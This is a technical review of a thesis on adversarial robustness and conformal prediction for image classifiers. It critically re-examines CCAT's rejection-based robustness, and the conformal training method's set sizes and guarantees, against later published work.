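Stutz also discusses a much stronger attack from a 2022 evaluation, which used 100 restarts of 1,000 steps each and raised the robust error to 92.5%. He argues that the computing time such attacks need, up to 2,077 minutes in this case, may be protection enough in many applications. That is a weak defence. If the run covered 1,000 test images, as Stutz's own tests do, it took about two minutes per image, and a real attacker may need to fool the model on only one.

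Later work also casts doubt on the idea that only very long attacks succeed. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), Chen, Raghuram and colleagues trained CCAT by Stutz's recipe and compared his backtracking attack with one of their own. His used ten restarts of 1,000 steps, while theirs used five restarts of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. They report robust accuracy on CIFAR10, counting a rejected attack as a success for the model and setting the threshold to keep 95% of correctly classified clean images.

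Under the new attack, CCAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 43.7% to 27.7%. Standard adversarial training with the same rejection rule achieved 50.0%. With ε doubled, CCAT's robust accuracy fell from 38.2% to 8.8%. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) describes CCAT as reliably rejecting perturbed inputs, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

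The MNIST result held up better. At ε = 0.4, CCAT still had a robust accuracy of 75.5%, while adversarial training and TRADES with rejection both had 0%. So CCAT's uncertainty does extend to larger changes on simple images, but on CIFAR10 most of its apparent robustness to them was due to a weak attack. These re-evaluations used only L∞ attacks. CCAT's large advantage under the other norms has not been re-tested in the same way, and it could shrink too.

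### Is detection easier than classification?

CCAT relies on the idea that recognising a suspicious image is easier than classifying it correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that the two tasks are closely linked. If a model with a reject option is robust up to ε, it can be turned into a classifier without that option that is robust up to ε/2.

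If the model accepts an attacked image, the constructed classifier uses the model's label. If the model rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 for an image that the model accepts and uses that image's label. Such an image exists because the original is within ε/2 and the model accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. Within that distance, the model either labels an image correctly or rejects it, so the label of the accepted image is correct. However, the search can take an impractical amount of computing.

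Tramèr uses the proof as a plausibility check. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. For example, one detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR10 for L2 changes up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy for changes up to 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%.

The same check works approximately for CCAT, which is not among the 14, because the two ways of scoring treat rejected clean images slightly differently. Stutz's L∞ result on CIFAR10 implies a classifier with about 32% robust accuracy at ε = 0.015. This is plausible, because the best classifiers already had about 79% at the slightly larger ε = 4/255. The L2 result implies about 48% at ε = 1.0, which is also plausible, because the best classifier had 66% at 0.85 and 36% at 1.35.

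The MNIST result for L2 deserves more suspicion because an error of 0.3% at ε = 3 implies nearly perfect classification at ε = 1.5, whereas the closest figure Tramèr gives for a known classifier is 72% at ε = 2.1.

The proof also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust up to ε, which rejects any image that has a differently classified image within ε/2. In principle, the 79% classifier could become a detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, far better than CCAT. Its accuracy on clean images would also drop to 79%, because the detector would reject clean images too close to a class boundary.

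Chen and colleagues built a practical method called CPR on a similar principle. It runs a short attack on each incoming image and rejects the image if a tiny change alters the prediction. Applied to a TRADES network, CPR reached 57.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR10 under their strongest attacks, about twice CCAT's figure. The underlying network still learns confident labels inside the ball, which Stutz wanted to avoid.

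A reject option can still help. Doubling the attack size a model can handle is a real gain, and a fast detector may be easier to build than an equally fast classifier. But Tramèr also shows that proven conflicts between accuracy and robustness carry over to detectors, though at a different attack size, so where such a conflict exists, letting a model reject inputs does not remove it.

### What a refusal costs

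Stutz's scoring does not penalize a model for rejecting an attacked image. *ATRO* (2020), a later method for adversarial training with rejection, assigns a penalty of c to each rejection and 1 to each mistake. If c = 0, a model can reject every image without penalty. With two classes and c of at least 1/2, rejecting is never better than guessing at random, which has an average penalty of 1/2. Stutz's 99% rule stops a model from rejecting most clean images but does not limit how many attacked images it can reject.

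Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that refuses to classify a slightly altered speed-limit sign and then needs a human to step in. They found that, for 99.3% of MNIST test images, some change of at most 0.02 makes CCAT reject the image, although CCAT was trained with ε = 0.3.

The formula for λ makes this predictable. With ten classes, the target for the true class falls below 0.6 once the change exceeds about 6% of ε, or about 0.017 for ε = 0.3. With a threshold like the one on SVHN, a network that learned its targets exactly would start refusing to classify inputs at that point.

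Chen and colleagues therefore also counted an image as lost if an attacker could cause a rejection with a change of at most 5% of ε. On CIFAR10, that is less than half of one pixel brightness level. CCAT lost every image by this measure, adversarial training with rejection lost 50.1%, and CPR on a TRADES network lost 42.9%. Frequent rejections may be acceptable if a doctor can look at each rejected scan, but CCAT is easy to attack if the aim is to stop the system from working.

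The word "calibrated" in CCAT's name can also mislead. A classifier is normally called calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports that CCAT scored best on one calibration measure by lowering its confidence under noise regardless of its accuracy. Low confidence in a correct prediction is also miscalibration, and an attacker can cause it deliberately.

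Standard adversarial training may already provide much of the uncertainty a user needs. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) measures how well a model's uncertainty separates its correct predictions from its wrong ones, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Under AutoAttack, standard adversarial training scored 97.5% and TRADES 93.0%, even though TRADES classified slightly more of the attacked images correctly. These scores may be too high, because AutoAttack does not specifically look for confident mistakes. AutoAttack also underestimated CCAT's robust error, giving 22.4% when a search for better attacks found 73.1%.

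## Training a model to predict sets of classes with a guarantee

CCAT represents uncertainty with a single confidence value, and there is no proven limit on how often an attacker can defeat it. In chapter 8, Stutz turns to conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed before deep learning dominated image classification. It predicts sets of classes with a guarantee that holds for any classifier, but a poor classifier produces large, uninformative sets. Conformal training (ConfTr) is designed to make these sets smaller.

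### From probabilities to a set

The user first picks α, the acceptable share of sets that miss the true class, and sets aside some labelled images that the network did not train on. In the simplest version, the threshold method, the network classifies each of these calibration images, and the probability it gives to the true class is the image's conformity score. With n calibration images, the threshold τ is the α(n + 1)-th smallest score, rounding down if that is not a whole number. For a new image x, the set contains every class whose probability reaches τ:

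C(x) = {k : fₖ(x; w) ≥ τ}

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, τ is the 10th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.12 and the network gives a new photograph probabilities of 0.52 for cat, 0.27 for dog, 0.13 for deer, 0.05 for frog and 0.03 for all other classes together. The set is {cat, dog, deer}. If the network gives another photograph a probability of 0.97 for ship, the set is just {ship}.

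The guarantee, for a new image X with true class Y, is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. Images drawn independently from the same source meet this condition. Without ties, the new image's true-class probability is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked among the 99 calibration scores. The set misses the true class only if that probability is in one of the lowest ten places, so the coverage is 90%. For any n and α, coverage without ties is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which here means between 90% and 91%. This holds even if the network's probabilities are inaccurate.

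Stutz also uses adaptive prediction sets (APS), which scores each class by adding the total probability of all more likely classes to a random fraction of its own. If that fraction is one half, the cat photograph gives scores of 0.26 for cat, 0.655 for dog, 0.855 for deer and 0.945 for frog. With APS, more likely classes have lower scores, so the set contains the classes that score at or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the set is again {cat, dog, deer}.

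### What the average hides

The 90% coverage is an average over new images and over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration images, the true coverage of any one threshold typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. A larger calibration set reduces this difference.

Coverage can differ between classes, however many calibration images are used. If nine in ten skin images show a harmless condition and one in ten shows a tumour, sets that always include the right answer for the harmless condition and never for the tumour have 90% coverage. Calibrating a separate threshold for each class gives each class its own guarantee. But Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Class Adaptive Conformal Training*, note that this often makes the sets for rare classes too large to be useful, because those classes have few calibration images. A guarantee for each individual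 input would need further assumptions about the data.

### Calibration inside the training loop

Conformal prediction is normally applied after training, so the network never learns to produce small sets. Colombo and Vovk (2020), in *Training conformal predictors*, had already proposed training for this purpose. They used a model with a single adjustable parameter to tell one handwritten digit from the others. Choosing the parameter for conformal performance rather than accuracy made wrong labels easier to exclude in 39 of 40 comparisons, but it increased classification errors in 35 of them.

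ConfTr applies the idea to neural networks by simulating conformal prediction on every small batch of training images. It splits the batch in half at random, computes τ from one half and forms sets for the other, then adjusts the weights to make those sets smaller.

This requires gradients, but a class is either in a set or out of it, and a tiny change to the weights usually changes nothing. Stutz therefore gives each class a degree of membership between 0 and 1:

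cₖ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sₖ(x) − τ)/T))

Here sₖ is the score of class k. During training, Stutz uses the logarithm of the class's probability as its score. A class at the threshold has a membership of 0.5, and a smaller temperature T makes the change from 0 to 1 more abrupt. Finding τ involves sorting the scores, so Stutz uses a smooth approximation of sorting that lets gradients pass through the threshold as well.

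The size loss adds up the memberships and subtracts an allowance κ, normally 1, so that a set with one class costs nothing:

Ω(x) = max(0, Σₖ cₖ(x) − κ)

If the memberships add up to 2.2, the loss is 1.2. To reduce it, the network has to separate the scores of true classes from those of wrong ones, because if it lowered every score, the threshold would fall too.

An optional classification loss controls which classes enter the set. Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*, give it as

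L_class = Σₖ M(y, k) · [(1 − cₖ) · 1(k = y) + cₖ · 1(k ≠ y)]

The function 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term penalizes leaving out the true class y, and the second penalizes including a wrong class k. The user sets the weights M(y, k). In the basic version, only the weights for the true class are nonzero. The thesis prints this formula with cₖ and 1 − cₖ swapped, which would reward the network for leaving out the true class. The surrounding text describes the intended behaviour correctly, so this looks like a misprint.

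Training then minimizes the logarithm of the average of L_class + λΩ, where λ controls how much small sets matter. The smooth approximations give no exact guarantee, and the program discards the thresholds used in training. After training, the user calibrates the network on held-out images with the ordinary, non-smooth method. The guarantee then holds regardless of how well training went.

### How much smaller the sets become

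For each method, Stutz trained ten models on resampled training sets and tested every model on ten random splits into calibration and test images. The table gives the average set size, or inefficiency, over these 100 trials with α = 0.01. EMNIST has 52 classes of handwritten letters.

| Dataset | Threshold, normal training | Threshold, ConfTr | Threshold, ConfTr with classification loss | APS, normal training | APS, ConfTr with classification loss |
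|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.23 | 2.18 | 2.11 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.05 | 1.69 | 1.67 | 2.36 | 1.72 |
| EMNIST | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.49 | 4.23 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR10 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 2.84 | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR100 | 10.63 | 10.78 | 10.44 | 16.62 | 12.73 |

With the threshold method, the improvement that Stutz describes as consistent depends on including the classification loss in training. Without that loss, ConfTr gains nothing on EMNIST and does slightly worse than normal training on CIFAR100. The gains with APS are much larger, but APS starts from larger sets. On CIFAR100, the threshold method with normal training gives sets of 10.63 classes, smaller than the 12.73 that ConfTr achieves with APS.

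The CIFAR gains are probably small partly because Stutz trained only the last layer there, on features from a normally trained network. These results therefore do not show how well ConfTr would work for training a whole network on photographs.

ConfTr also lowers accuracy. On MNIST, the share of images whose most probable class was correct fell from 92.39% to 91.18% with the classification loss, and to 90.24% without it. Stutz and his co-authors report accuracy drops of 2 to 6% when training from scratch. ConfTr still produces smaller sets, which suggests that the usual training loss is not ideal for conformal prediction.

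In concurrent work, Anthony Bellotti (2021) also trained a network to produce small sets, but with a fixed threshold. With a fixed threshold, the network can reduce the size loss most easily by predicting empty sets, so a second loss has to push coverage back up to its target. Bellotti reduced set sizes with linear models, but in Stutz's tests the method produced larger sets than normal training did on MNIST, EMNIST and CIFAR100, averaging 3.48 classes on EMNIST.

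### Keeping groups of classes apart

ConfTr can also control what the sets contain. Stutz's motivation is medical. A set that mixes low-risk and high-risk conditions could frighten a patient or lead to unnecessary tests, so a doctor may want sets that keep the two apart.

Stutz tested this on CIFAR100, with 35 human-made classes and 65 natural ones. After ordinary ConfTr, 40.09% of the sets for human-made objects contained at least one natural class. Penalizing natural classes in these sets lowered the figure to 15.77%. But the average set grew from 10.44 to 16.50 classes, a 58% rise that Stutz calls "slight" in the thesis. The share of natural images whose sets contained a human-made class also rose, from 29.6% to 70.26%.

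Penalizing only this second kind of overlap worked better. That overlap fell to 17.56% and the average set grew only to 11.35 classes, but the first kind of overlap rose to 45.37%. A hospital would have to check both kinds before using such a penalty.

Changing the size of the sets for a particular class was easier. Stutz gave the size loss ten times the weight for images of one CIFAR10 class at a time. For many classes, including cats, this shrank the sets for that class by 20% or more, though the average set size over all classes usually rose slightly. For groups of five related classes on CIFAR100, some reductions exceeded 30%.

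### Noisy gradients and later methods

None of Stutz's experiments used medical images. *Conformal Risk Minimization with Variance Reduction* (Noorani, Romero and colleagues, 2024) later tested ConfTr on OrganA-MNIST, a collection of abdominal CT scans. Even with tuned settings, ConfTr produced sets averaging 6.36 classes, compared with 4.82 for normal training.

They traced the problem to the threshold's gradient. The threshold is the score of one calibration image, so its gradient depends on that image alone. A larger batch makes the threshold more accurate but does not average out the noise in this gradient. Their method, VR-ConfTr, averages the gradients of several images with scores close to the threshold. On CIFAR10 with α = 0.1, it reduced the average set to 2.51 classes, from 2.81 with ConfTr and 2.88 with normal training. On the CT scans, its average set had 4.78 classes, too close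 to normal training's 4.82 to count as an improvement given how much the runs varied.

The batch also has to be large enough to estimate the threshold. Stutz found that training on MNIST failed with batches of 100, which leave 50 images for calibration. With α = 0.01, that is too few, because the threshold would be the 0.51th smallest score.

In *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training*, Shi, Shahrokhi and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed DPSM, a method that learns the threshold gradually over the whole of training instead of computing a new one from each batch. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the error in the size loss then shrinks with the size of the training set instead of depending on the much smaller batch.

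With α = 0.1, DPSM's sets were 20.46% smaller on average than those of the best earlier method. Most of that gain came from one dataset, Caltech-101, where the reductions ranged from 44% to 59%. On CIFAR100 and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, the average reduction was between 5% and 6%. On Caltech-101 with the threshold method, DPSM's sets averaged about 0.9 classes, so at least one image in ten must have received an empty set. An empty set lowers the average but does not help the user. Stutz's size loss allows one class without penalty, so it does not reward an empty set over a set of one class. DPSM's size loss has no such allowance.

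The comparison also included the method from *Training Uncertainty-Aware Classifiers with Conformalized Deep Learning* (Einbinder, Romano and colleagues, 2022), which reduces overconfidence instead of directly shrinking the sets. When used with the threshold method, it produced smaller sets than ConfTr in five of six tests.

Another successor, *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), includes ConfTr as a special case and computes the threshold's gradient exactly instead of through smooth sorting. Separately, smoothing set membership can leave the smooth set size that training minimizes far from the real set size, as happens on CIFAR100 with two common network designs.

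ConfTr uses one weight λ for the size loss, so common classes dominate the training. CaCT, a method by Marani and colleagues, gives each class its own weight and raises it when that class's sets are too large on validation images. The table gives average set sizes for the threshold method with α = 0.1. In CIFAR100-LT, some classes have far fewer training images than others.

| Dataset | Normal training | ConfTr | DPSM | CaCT |
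|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.96 | 3.45 | 3.50 | 2.14 |
| CIFAR10 | 3.31 | 2.89 | 2.69 | 2.45 |
| CIFAR100 | 3.41 | 4.76 | 2.81 | 2.56 |
| CIFAR100-LT | 8.30 | 7.84 | 4.21 | 3.03 |
| ImageNet | 5.87 | 5.45 | 5.00 | 4.99 |

ConfTr again does worse than normal training on two datasets. But the MNIST figures are strangely high, so the ranking may not hold for well-trained networks. A classifier that is right on more than 90% of images can reach 90% coverage with about one class per image, and Stutz's simple linear model needed only 2.23 classes for 99% coverage.

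CaCT also made coverage more even across classes, though it doesn't guarantee coverage for each class. On CIFAR100-LT, the coverage of individual classes differed from the 90% target by an average of 4.53 percentage points, compared with 6.31 for ConfTr.

All of these methods assume the calibration labels are correct. In *Conformal Prediction under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), Stutz and colleagues examined skin images on which experts often disagreed. Researchers usually keep only the label with the most support, so the guarantee covers that label and not the full range of expert opinion. When Stutz and colleagues calibrated for 72% coverage in this way, coverage of the experts' labels fell short by 10% on average. They closed the gap by drawing several labels for each calibration image, in proportion to how plausible each label was given the experts' opinions.

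### Conformal prediction under attack

An attacker who alters new images but not the calibration images breaks exchangeability. In the earlier example, the attacker can remove the true class from the set just by lowering the probability of cat from 0.52 to below 0.12. ConfTr does not protect against this, because its guarantee comes from the same calibration.

*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler et al., 2022) restored a guarantee for attacks up to a chosen L2 size δ. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and averages each class's score over the copies. Once this average is transformed by Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, an attack of size δ can change it by at most δ/σ. Loosening the threshold by δ/σ therefore keeps the true class in the set at least as often as before the attack.

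Suppose the probabilities in the cat example are averages over noisy copies, with δ = 0.125 and σ = 0.25. The margin is then 0.5. On the transformed scale, the threshold of 0.12 is about −1.175. Subtracting the margin gives −1.675, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.047. The set now includes frog, which has a probability of 0.05. A stronger attack requires a wider margin, which adds more classes to the set.

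The averages are also estimates, because a program can try only a limited number of noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) that the original guarantee did not account for the error in these estimates. When they corrected for it, the method returned every class for every image in their tests on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet.

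They then reduced the sets by transforming the scores after training and by adapting ConfTr to simulate the robust calibration during training. At best, the sets shrank to about 2.3 of 10 classes on CIFAR10, 18 of 100 on CIFAR100 and 59 of 1,000 on ImageNet. These sets carry a guarantee against small L2 changes, but 59 candidates are too many for most decisions. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi et al., 2024) derived tighter limits on how far an attack can move the scores, which makes the sets smaller. Its guarantees also cover an attacker who tampers with the calibration data.
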